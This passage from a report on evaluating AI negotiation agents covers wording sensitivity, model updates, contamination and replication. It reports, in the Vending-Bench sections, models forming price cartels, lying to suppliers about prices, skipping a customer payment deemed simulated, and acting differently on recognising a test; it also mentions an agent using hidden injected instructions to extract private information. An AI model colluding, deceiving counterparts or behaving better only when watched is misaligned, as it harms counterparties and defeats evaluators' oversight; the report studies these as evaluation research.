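The fall from 94.6% to 64.1% is therefore real, but it comes from changing the game. Copies of Opus 5.5 ask for too much when they know each other's limits and have only one chance to name a price. This result doesn't measure how well Opus haggles when it can respond to a refusal.

Giving agents exact values had more varied effects when they could talk. In two-resource trades across 90 markets, with up to eight messages, exact values lowered the joint gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but raised it from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. With ten resources, where good trades are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models.

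The number of messages also affected how the surplus was split. In bargaining over one item with exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals when they made the only offer and 0.4% when they could only respond to one. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. A benchmark that allowed one offer and always let the seller make it would make GPT-5.1 look like an excellent seller.

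Erdogan and colleagues used one fixed wording for each market, so their results don't show how much paraphrases would change these effects. The trading game's prompt also advises agents to look for a better offer rather than accept one merely because it is profitable. Without that advice, exact information might have done less harm. The intervals reflect differences between markets but not between repeated runs. The auction result extends beyond copies of one model, since all six pairings of four different models also did worse with exact information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

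### Testing over many wordings

To measure paraphrase error, researchers have to sample wordings the way they sample scenarios. They first write down each side's payoff, information and permitted moves, which must stay the same. They then write perhaps a dozen versions of the instructions that differ in phrasing, order and layout. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their prompt templates, and on ARC-Challenge twelve templates gave nearly the same results as more than a hundred.

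Before running any model, people should check that the versions are equivalent. Zaman and colleagues, for example, checked that their paraphrases added no mention of rewards or penalties. Removing a version later because one model misread it would hide the error the test is meant to find.

To test sensitivity to wording, every model plays the same scenarios in both roles under every version of the instructions. The two sides' versions also need to vary independently to show the effect on each side. If both sides always get the same version, one that sounds aggressive may make both tougher. Their shares of the deal would then barely change, even if impasses became more common.

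The results should include each model's average score, the spread of its scores across wordings, and its rank under each wording. In this invented example, four models negotiate under three wordings, and each score is an average share of the surplus.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 63% | 61.7% | 1.5 points |
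| B | 55% | 52% | 57% | 54.7% | 2.5 points |
| C | 54% | 56% | 53% | 54.3% | 1.5 points |
| D | 41% | 43% | 38% | 40.7% | 2.5 points |

To check whether the order survives, researchers can calculate Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of wordings. If *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*K*(*K*² − 1)]

Wordings 1 and 3 give the same order, so ρ between them is 1. B and C swap places under wording 2, so the sum of *d*² between wording 2 and either of the others is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The average ρ over the three pairs is about 0.87.

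This average should come with the number of wordings under which each model beats each other model. Here A is first and D is last under all three wordings, but B beats C under only two. A benchmark could safely rank A first and D last but should report B and C as tied.

The spread also has to exceed what chance would produce. If each score comes from 100 independent negotiations with a standard deviation of 25 points, chance would typically produce a spread of about 2.5 points between wordings. None of the four models has a larger spread than that, so the table contains no evidence that wording matters. With 1,000 negotiations per score, the typical chance spread would be about 0.8 points, and a spread of 2.5 would be much more likely to reflect the wording.

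## Model updates, contamination and recognised tests

Even a benchmark that samples many wordings can give results that don't apply to the model a firm will use. The provider may have replaced the model since the results were published, the model's training data may have included the scenarios, or the model may recognise the test and bargain differently from how it would for a real client.

### Negotiating behaviour changes between releases

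Providers sometimes update the model behind a fixed name, and they regularly release new models and switch off old ones. In the standard example of such an update, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall in working programs came from extra formatting marks that the June version put around its code. In an arena with a strict parser, the same change could turn deals into impasses.

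The clearest recent evidence about negotiation comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run small businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year, which includes haggling with suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

A newer model can bargain worse than its predecessor. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted.

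Tactics also changed from release to release. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The table covers later releases, using the Opus 4.8 post, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and, for some of the July results, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

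| Claude model | Month in 2026 | Rivals in the arena | Price agreements | Haggling with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Some, but fewer than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | June | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | The only model to propose any, over five games | Invented a competing quote |
| Opus 5 | July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined some in all six games | Invented competing quotes |
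| Opus 5.5 | September | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games | Invented past prices |

The change from six games out of six to none out of four is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.005 by Fisher's exact test). But the opponents changed too, and a price agreement needs a willing partner. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement in July, but neither rival colluded in September. The new Claude model, Opus 5.5, seems to account for at least part of the difference, because Andon Labs found about thirty occasions on which it considered and rejected collusion.

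The step back from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is less certain. In another Andon Labs business simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents in the arena, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but Andon Labs found that its rate of price coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8 after accounting for this.

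A new release can drop one tactic and keep another. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but still lied to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The rival matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Models from the same generation can also differ. GPT-6 Astra never lied in the test, but GPT-6 Sol, which costs about an eighth as much to run, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. A firm that bought Sol after reading about Astra would get a less honest negotiator than the one it had read about.

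### What fixed versions and open weights solve

Many providers offer dated copies of a model, and researchers can avoid the problem that GPT-4 posed in 2023 by naming the exact copy they tested. They also need to record the settings. Opus 4.8 did much better on Vending-Bench 2 at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning used up the space in which the agent keeps its history. At "Max" the agent wrote about five times as much reasoning, and the software condensed the history more than twice as often, so the agent may have forgotten more.

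A dated copy of a model can be used only until the provider switches it off, and a tournament depends on several such copies. Of the five models in the bilateral-trade tournament, only DeepSeek-V3 has weights that anyone can download. If OpenAI retired o3, a new seller could face only four of the original five buyers, and its average would no longer be comparable with the published ones. *TERMS-Bench* is less exposed because its counterpart follows fixed rules, but it still depends on GPT-5.2 for the counterpart's wording. Tactic frequencies measured by an LLM judge depend on the judge model in the same way.

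With open weights, researchers can rerun the same model for as long as they keep the files. They also need the original prompts and code, and hardware that can hold the weights at the original precision. The Scoreable Games replications lacked some of these, which is one reason their results for Mixtral and Llama 2 are hard to interpret. Rerunning an old model doesn't show how newer models bargain, so a benchmark also has to test each new release. It could keep a few open-weight models as permanent opponents so that scores from different years remain comparable. These opponents would gradually become too weak to distinguish between the best models, so the benchmark would need current opponents too.

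Some benchmarks can't be rerun even when the models are available. The developers of elizaOS, an open-source agent framework, found in May 2026 that Andon Labs had not published runnable code for Vending-Bench, so they rebuilt the benchmark from the paper. Withholding the code makes independent checks harder but also helps keep the test out of training data.

### What a model can learn from a published scenario

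Many negotiation scenarios have been public for years. The score sheets and code for the Scoreable Games are online, and *PieArena* adapts business-school cases. A search for leaked copies would have to cover several names, because the February 2026 version of the paper calls Hire Talent "Top Talent", Service Quote "Twisted Tree" and IP License "Z-lab".

A model that has memorised a scenario may also have memorised the other side's confidential instructions. In the 40/60 game, a seller that recalls the published set-up can hold out for 59, because the set-up includes the buyer's limit of 60. At that price the seller would get 95% of the surplus. The program would record the payoff correctly, but the score would mostly measure memory.

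A model may instead have learned only the best deal, perhaps from a teaching note or a student's write-up. In a job negotiation, it might push for an early start and a higher salary because those terms are the best deal in the published case, without working out what either side wants. This inflates its score for value creation even if it never learned the other side's reservation value.

Knowledge of bargaining theory is different because it helps in cases the model has never seen. A model trained on textbooks may have learned to ask about the other side's priorities and to give way on terms worth little to its own side. Students learn the same things in a negotiation course, so this knowledge is part of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

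A high score doesn't show how the model achieved it. For example, GPT-4o mini passed 90% of base Scoreable Games alone. It may have inferred a compromise from the game's description, as García and colleagues suggest, or recalled the published score sheets.

### Changing the payoffs, the story or both

To find out whether a model relies on recall, a researcher can change part of a scenario and see whether the model adjusts.

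| Test | What stays the same | Sign of recall | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered payoffs | The story | The agents still settle on the old best deal | They misread the new payoffs |
| New story | The payoffs | The score falls | The new story gives fewer clues about what each side wants |
| Fresh scenario | Neither | The score is lower than on published cases of similar difficulty | The new case is harder than it looks |

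Changing the payoffs gives the most specific evidence of memorisation, because a model that relies on memory should make a predictable mistake. Suppose a published job negotiation leaves two terms open. An early start raises the employer's payoff by 10 and lowers the candidate's by 4, while remote work raises the candidate's payoff by 9 and lowers the employer's by 5. The best deal includes both terms, for a joint gain of 10. If the researcher increases the candidate's loss from an early start to 12, the best deal is remote work with a later start, for a joint gain of 4. Agents that still agree to both terms from memory would achieve a joint gain of only 2.

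The researcher also needs to know whether the altered case is harder. Suppose a model achieves 95% of the possible gain in the published case and 65% in the altered one, while people who have seen neither case achieve 80% and 75%. The people's score falls by 5 points and the model's by 30, so difficulty leaves about 25 points of the model's drop unexplained. The obvious explanation is that the model recalled the published case, especially if it keeps returning to the old deal in the altered one.

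The Scoreable Games already include a new-story test, a rewritten version of the base game that keeps the scores but changes the names. GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini did at least as well on it as on the original. Mistral-Small fell from 80% to 60%, but with 20 runs of each version, a gap that large would often occur by chance (p ≈ 0.30). Detecting a fall of that size with 80% probability would take about 79 runs of each version. The rewritten game is also public, so a model may have been trained on both versions.

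Scenarios written after the model's training data ends avoid this problem, but only until they are published. For price games, it is easier to draw new reservation values at random, as Bergemann and colleagues do. The model may have memorised a product's Amazon price, but not a reservation value that didn't exist when it was trained. Drawing new payoffs for a multi-issue case is harder because they have to fit the story and leave room for worthwhile trades.

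Even a new scenario can leak during testing. A researcher who tests a commercial model sends both sides' private instructions to the provider, so the scenario stays private only if the provider keeps those requests out of its training data.

### Does competitive play resist contamination?

Zhu and colleagues argue that cross-play is also harder to game than an exam. An exam has fixed answers that a model can memorise. Hiding the questions makes the test less transparent, and they can still leak. In a negotiation between two models, the best move depends on the opponent, so a model cannot memorise a complete answer.

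Competition protects a negotiation benchmark much better against memorised conversations than against memorised payoffs. The best reply to an offer of 48 may depend on the opponent, but knowing that the opponent can pay 60 helps against almost anyone. If only one of two models recalls the case, its advantage will look like bargaining skill in the ranking. In Main Street, where GPT-5 negotiated with students over a property, recalling the seller's limit would have given it the same kind of advantage. There is no evidence that it did so, but competition alone wouldn't have prevented it.

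The argument also does not cover mirror-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself. In the SnyderMed job-offer scenario, the payoff formula fixes the maximum joint gain, and if a model has memorised the best deal, its two copies can agree to it at once. GPT-5 reached 96.0% of that maximum, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

The results suggest some models were not simply recalling the answer. When Zhu and colleagues added modules for tracking the negotiation and planning moves, Grok 3 rose from 85.4% to 96.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 80.0% to 90.3%. A planning aid shouldn't have helped that much if those models already knew the best deal and used it. GPT-5 gained only one point, which is consistent with either recall or skill.

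Developers can also train a model against the opponents it will meet. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, trained small models against GPT-4.1. If an arena tested those models against GPT-4.1, part of their payoff would come from practice with that particular opponent. A benchmark could guard against this by keeping some opponents secret, though this would make it somewhat less transparent.

### Six runs of Vending-Bench Arena

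Models can also learn what a benchmark looks like from publicity about it. By mid-2026, news sites had described Vending-Bench's dishonest suppliers and price wars in detail, and a model trained on those reports might recognise the set-up. A model can also recognise a test without such reports if the simulation looks artificial.

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran six games of Vending-Bench Arena between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each model managed a vending machine on a busy tourist street in San Francisco and tried to earn more than the others. Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems but not which model was using each human pseudonym. They could complain to a management address, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and no one intervened.

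GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement, a minimum of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once its rivals had accepted, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked management to penalise or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

Across the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also proposed or joined price cartels in every game. According to TechFeed, it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. Opus 5 still did not win. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying customers $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5.

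The counts of broken agreements depend on how the company classified events like the first price cut. If any price below $2.15 is a breach, both models broke the agreement, but if the agreement ended when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut it, Opus 5 only responded. Comparing the models also requires the number of agreements each one made, because a model that broke 11 of 30 would be more reliable than one that broke two of two. Several breaches in one game may also stem from the same price war, which would make 11 breaches weaker evidence than 11 independent cases.

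According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Andon Labs acknowledged that the models recognised that they were in a simulation, and said that Vending-Bench provides individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy models are. Co-founder Lukas Petersson nevertheless argued that the artificial setting was no reason to dismiss the results. He said that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

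The solo scores require similar caution. TechRepublic attributes Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to competitive play, but it comes from the single-player test. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. With margins that wide, the $245 lead is far too small to show that Opus 5 runs the business better.

### How recognising a test can change the result

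A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would with real people. When Fable 5 owed a customer money, it reasoned that it could skip the payment because customers were part of the simulation. This behaviour may show how an agent treats real customers, or only how it acts when it thinks nobody can be hurt (AI Engineer, 2026, summarising a talk by Petersson).

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In some runs, Opus 4.8 considered what penalties the simulation might contain and declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that more often gave ethical reasons for refusing. If Opus 4.8 avoids collusion mainly because it expects a penalty, its good results may not carry over to a market where it expects none.

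To see why the direction matters, suppose a model recognises 80% of test negotiations as tests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. The table shows how often it would lie in each setting.

| Lying when it suspects a test | Lying when it doesn't | Rate in the benchmark | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 26% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% | 29% |

The benchmark overstates lying by 15 points in the first row and understates it by 15 points in the second, though the model recognises tests equally often in both. Researchers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how that changes its behaviour.

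cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for reporting only how common it is. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript for whether awareness of a test influenced a choice. The judge found such an influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't show whether the influence made the models more honest or less. The small rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also seems unlikely to explain the disappearance of cartels between those releases, though the audit used different scenarios from the arena.

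Different tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same release. Anthropic's alignment tests rated Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, whereas Andon Labs found Fable 5 worse than Opus 4.8. Test recognition is one possible reason. Another is that the arena rewards only money, which puts more pressure on a model to cheat than many audits do.

To test whether a model negotiates differently when it recognises a test, researchers could keep the payoffs and messages the same and randomly vary how artificial the setting looks. Half the sellers might deal with "Supplier 1" and receive identical automatic replies, while the rest deal with a company that has a plausible name, an address and an order history. Researchers would first check that the realistic version makes the model less suspicious, then compare lies, broken promises and prices between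 the groups. If the model still suspects a test in the realistic version, finding no difference would be weak evidence of how it treats real clients. Comparing transcripts in which a model mentions a simulation with those in which it doesn't would be less informative than this experiment, because an unusual situation might cause both the remark and the bad behaviour.

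## Which reported rankings and tactics hold across studies

A claim about how models bargain is more credible when a second study supports it, but how much depends on what that study repeated. In an exact replication, researchers run the same code on the same models and scenarios. This can expose a lucky result or a faulty description, but both runs share any flaw in the game or the scoring. In a conceptual replication, researchers test the same claim with a different game, model or scorer. If the result holds, a shared flaw is a less likely explanation, but if it doesn't, either the claim is wrong or the changes may have affected the result. Mere agreement, in which two studies report similar results without testing the same claim, is weaker evidence.

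Suppose a study finds that sellers in the 40/60 game earn more when told to open at 80. Rerunning the study's files on the same model would be an exact replication, and testing high opening demands in salary talks with a newer model would be a conceptual replication. A tournament whose winner happened to open high would be consistent with the finding but would not replicate it, because that seller may have won for other reasons.

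The Amsterdam reruns of the Scoreable Games come closest to exact replication. Both teams used the original code but replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini. For the other rankings and tactics discussed below, the evidence is conceptual replication at best.

### Posing as desperate

The claim that an agent gains by posing as desperate comes from Bianchi and colleagues, who tested it in 2024 on their platform, NegotiationArena. The platform has the three games introduced earlier: the 40/60 sale, the resource exchange, and the ultimatum game, in which two agents split $100 and both get nothing if they can't agree. The researchers compared four models by running 60 negotiations for each ordered pair in each game.

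Tactics were tested only on GPT-4. An ordinary copy always played first. The second copy either had no persona, was told to fake desperation and beg, or was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each version of the second copy played 80 games of each type.

The paper's abstract reports a 20% gain from desperation without linking it to a particular game. In the ultimatum game, where an ordinary second player averaged about $49, a 20% gain would be about $10. If individual results had a standard deviation of $20 (an assumed figure), the difference between two sets of 80 games would have a standard error of about $3, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gain.

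Bianchi and colleagues write that both personas raised the average payoff and the win rate in every game, but their detailed results are less uniform. In the ultimatum game, the cunning agent won 82% of the games that weren't ties, but it averaged about the same $49 as the ordinary agent because some of its games ended with nothing for either side. In the sale, the ordinary buyer already won every game by getting a price below 50, so neither persona could have raised its win rate.

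Both players were GPT-4, so the experiment can't show whether begging works on models in general or whether GPT-4 is unusually willing to give in to it. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* found that rewriting an appeal for money made no difference. This is the closest later evidence among the studies discussed so far, but the study did not test desperation itself, so it is not a failed replication. A better test would give newer models the original persona prompts and vary which model begs and which one listens.

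### The design of the MIT competition

There is much more data on friendliness. The MIT competition took place online in February 2025 (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). PNAS published the results in June 2026, and the preprint, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), contains detailed tables.

Entrants wrote only the instructions for their agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.20, partly because the model was cheap. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the sale of a used table. After feedback, 197 agents entered the final round, which consisted of a chair sale, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, presumably once in each role. This gives 254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196 = 180,098 negotiations, which matches the published total.

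The total is large because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of agents, but it covers only one model, four scenarios and 451 sets of instructions. Many of the final agents were probably revisions of earlier ones, since 173 of the 278 entrants took part in both rounds.

To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score entrants' instructions to their agents from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm or forceful and pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions as a check. Agents might not have followed their instructions, but the transcripts suggest they did at least partly, since agents with warmer instructions asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language.

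Vaccaro and colleagues then fitted a regression for each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

The table uses their coefficients to show how much an agent's result changes with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. Results for the two sales are in units of price, and results for the two contracts are in points. "ns" marks effects that are not statistically significant.

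| Scenario | Average result | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 37.3 | +6.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 (ns) | +0.5 (ns) |
| Chair | 27.6 | +3.0 | −1.0 (ns) | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Employment | 1,634 | +112 | −33 | +26 (ns) | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 | +226 | −90 | −17 (ns) | +10 (ns) |

### Warm agents closed more deals on slightly worse terms

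Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. In the final round, 50 extra points of warmth multiplied the odds of a deal by about 1.65, which would raise a deal rate of 65% to about 75%. When warm agents reached a deal, they got the same terms as colder agents or slightly worse ones. The extra value they created also came from reaching more deals, since warmth had no significant effect on joint value in completed contracts.

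The scoring penalized impasses heavily. Agents without a deal got nothing in the sales and 500 points in the contracts, while a completed employment deal was worth about 2,140 points on average. If an impasse in the employment game had been worth more than about 1,870 points, and the agents had behaved the same way, the warm agents would have earned less than the cold ones.

After each negotiation, the agents rated their impression of the other side, but these ratings add little evidence beyond deal rates. Ratings after a deal clustered around 5.7, and a 50-point difference in warmth changed them by at most about 0.02. Warm agents therefore received higher ratings mostly because they reached deals more often. The reported correlation between such simulated ratings and people's ratings is 0.576, which is high enough for comparing many agents, but the simulated ratings cannot replace evidence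 from a client's actual business relationships.

The evidence on dominance is more mixed than the published summaries suggest. Dominance improved the terms of completed deals in the chair and employment scenarios but had no significant effect on them in the other two. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, but in the main regressions dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four scenarios. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal, but this is only indirect evidence that dominance leads to impasses. An agent can be both dominant and friendly, so coldness may explain the impasses better than dominance does.

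### Did warmth cause the results?

The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so the regressions can't establish that warmth caused the outcomes. Experienced negotiators may have written warmer instructions that also contained better advice about when to accept an offer. The main analysis doesn't control for the entrants' experience or for other tactics in their instructions.

GlobeNewswire credits the success of Therapist 2.0 to a combination of warmth and dominance, and reports that its creator told it, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." But the instructions also told the agent to open with an extreme offer, hide its alternatives, compare every offer with what it would get without a deal, and trust the stated points over its own sense of what was reasonable. The last two instructions may have helped GPT-4o mini more than the therapist's manner did.

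The competition's overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by reasoning step by step through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walkaway point before making offers. An agent in the preprint that appears to be the same one earned the most points in the contract games and the second-highest ratings from counterparts. It also kept its reasoning hidden from them. Because GPT-4o mini doesn't reason at length unless prompted, telling an agent to prepare this way could help much less with a newer model that reasons at length by default.

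The poor results of The Art of the Deal, the ruthless agent that others routinely walked away from, are just as hard to interpret. Its instructions dismissed fairness and reputation, so the results don't show how a curt but reasonable agent would do. Inject+Voss, the agent that used hidden instructions to extract private information, was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% on counterparts' ratings. The overall ranking counted both, so a client who cared only about price would have ranked the entries differently.

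An experiment could isolate the effect of warmth by randomly adding a friendly, neutral or cold paragraph to each of a sample of entries while leaving the strategy unchanged. NegotiationArena used this kind of design to test desperation. The Anthropic trial described at the start also found only a small effect when it compared ruthless and cooperative instructions, though cooperation isn't the same as friendliness.

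### Would warmth still pay with another model?

The benefit of warmth in the competition depended on how many impasses there were to avoid, and there were many. Between 25% and 36% of negotiations in each scenario ended without a deal. GPT-4o mini may be unusually prone to impasse, since it was the only one of 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* to close fewer than 95% of worthwhile deals.

If a newer model already closed 97% of rental deals, warmth could raise the deal rate by at most 3 percentage points, which would add about 65 points to the average score. If warmth still worsened the terms by about 90 points, a warm agent would score lower on average than one that wasn't warm.

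Friendly messages may have led agents in *TERMS-Bench* to concede too much, so warmth might help newer agents get better terms, though for a different reason from the one in the MIT results.

Results also depend on which agents compete, as in the earlier example of hardliners and soft agents. In Walsh's article, the senior researcher, Jared Curhan, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may tolerate being treated badly. In the multi-player trading games in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), by contrast, custom statistical agents earned more than either people or language models by making aggressive offers, even though other players often rejected those offers. A rejection may do an agent little harm when it has other chances to trade.

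Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and "nice" programs did best. In those tournaments, a program could retaliate in later rounds against an opponent that cheated. The MIT agents, however, negotiated without memory of earlier encounters, so any benefit from friendliness had to come within a single negotiation. The researchers acknowledge that repeated dealings could change the value of warmth.

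The warmth result holds across all four scenarios, including the table sale in the preliminary round, so the scenarios are partial conceptual replications within one project. Rerunning the same instructions on another model would be a much stronger test and need not cost much. At the token prices in the preprint, running all the chair negotiations on the larger GPT-4o would cost about $500, and the rental negotiations about $750.

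### Do stronger models get better terms?

The MIT competition kept the model fixed and varied the instructions, while *The Automated but Risky Game* did the opposite. In that study, Zhu and colleagues had nine models haggle over consumer products. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each pairing covered 50 products at five budget levels, for a planned total of 20,250 negotiations.

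o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 the worst. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers compared 39 cases in which seven pairings of models had all reached a deal. Buyers using GPT-3.5 or the smaller Qwen2.5 model paid about 2% more to a DeepSeek-R1 seller than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. A GPT-3.5 seller received 14.1% less from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer. That is the drop in sale price, and the seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If an item cost the seller 80 and would otherwise sell for 100, a price 14.1% lower would reduce the profit from 20 to about 6.

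This comparison can't show that general capability leads to better terms, because the researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 as the "strong" model after it had done well in the same study. Their experiment with six sizes of Qwen2.5, described earlier, is better evidence because the models' order by size was known in advance. The 2% effect that Stanford HAI reported is almost certainly this same result, so it doesn't count as evidence from a second study.

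There are conceptual replications, however. GPT-3.5 was also the weakest model in NegotiationArena's exchange game, o3 led the bilateral-trade tournament, and Anthropic's Project Deal found an advantage for Opus over Haiku among agents trading real goods. These studies used different games and recorded deals differently, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all of the results.

The advantage of stronger models is clearest when the gap in capability is large. Between similar models it often disappears, and Claude Opus 4.7 haggled better than its successor. Stronger models can also make some costly mistakes more often. In the consumer study, o3 accepted deals above the buyer's budget in 2.73% of cases, compared with 0.36% for GPT-4o mini. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience written into the instructions mattered far more than the models' capability.

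### Comparing the orders of models

Most negotiation benchmarks share too few models for a useful comparison of their rankings. NegotiationArena and the consumer study have only GPT-3.5 in common. PieArena shares at most two of its 13 models with either the consumer study or the bilateral-trade tournament.

The consumer study and the bilateral-trade tournament share three models: o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They rank in that order both on overall price performance in the consumer study and as sellers in the tournament, but two random orders of three models would match one time in six. The order also changes for buyers in the tournament, where DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4.1.

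Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. In the consumer study, GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit as a seller, ahead of o3. o3 had a low deal rate in that study but not in the bilateral-trade tournament. The finding that o3 gets good prices therefore has a conceptual replication, but the claim that it is the best seller overall does not.

GPT-4o mini's results also match only partly across the two studies. Its deal rate was low in both the consumer study and *TERMS-Bench*. In the deals it completed, it had the highest profit rate of any seller in the consumer study but claimed only 36.3% of the surplus against the *TERMS-Bench* simulator. A developer could call it a tough seller or a poor bargainer, depending on the benchmark.

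Even within NegotiationArena, the models' ranking depends on the game. Bianchi and colleagues call GPT-4 the best negotiator overall, and it was by far the best buyer, paying about 41 on average. But averaging each model's published payoffs against the other three puts GPT-4 third of four as the second player in the exchange game and last as the first player in the ultimatum game, where it averaged $56.8, slightly below GPT-3.5's $57.9. Claude 2.1 came first in both.

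### Spending limits, first offers and roles

Some findings about behaviour are easier to compare than rankings because they don't require the studies to share models. For example, buyers bargain less well when they have a generous spending limit. In the consumer study, the average discount fell by almost 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But with budgets 20% above retail, some models paid more than the listed price, often after telling the seller their budget. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models never did this.

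Bianchi and colleagues had found a similar weakness in GPT-4. When they raised the buyer's limit to about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's opening price with a higher offer in 41% of 100 trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested didn't significantly help. The later study is a reasonable conceptual replication because it used different products, models and prompts, and it suggests that stronger models have largely stopped making the most obvious version of the mistake.

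The influence of first offers has similar support. In NegotiationArena, the rank correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price was 0.716. This overstates the evidence for anchoring because the seller's cost also varied between games, and a higher cost gives a seller reason both to open higher and to refuse low prices. The apartment and shopping experiments described earlier give better evidence that an opening offer affects the deal. *LLM Rationalis?* also reports "anchoring", but uses the word for a different finding, that the four models tested tended to fix on extreme prices whether or not they had the stronger position.

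The studies differ on whether the choice of model matters more for the buyer or the seller. In NegotiationArena, all four models got similar prices as sellers but differed as buyers. In the consumer study, the average discount varied by at most 2.6 percentage points across buyer models facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by up to 14.9 points across seller models facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. The difference may arise because both sides in the consumer study started out knowing the retail price.

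The table lists the main claims with the type of support each has among these studies.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of replication |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as desperate raises payoffs by about 20% | Bianchi and colleagues, with GPT-4 on both sides | No replication identified among these studies |
| Hostile agents risk more impasses | The cunning persona in NegotiationArena and The Art of the Deal in the MIT competition | Mere agreement, based on two sets of instructions |
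| Warm instructions lead to more deals | Four MIT scenarios, all with GPT-4o mini | Conceptual across scenarios, but not across models |
| Warm instructions lead to better terms | MIT agents got equal or worse terms in completed deals | Not supported by the MIT results |
| Dominant instructions lead to better terms | Significant in two of the four MIT scenarios | Partial, within one project |
| Much stronger models get better terms | Consumer products, bilateral trade and Project Deal | Conceptual |
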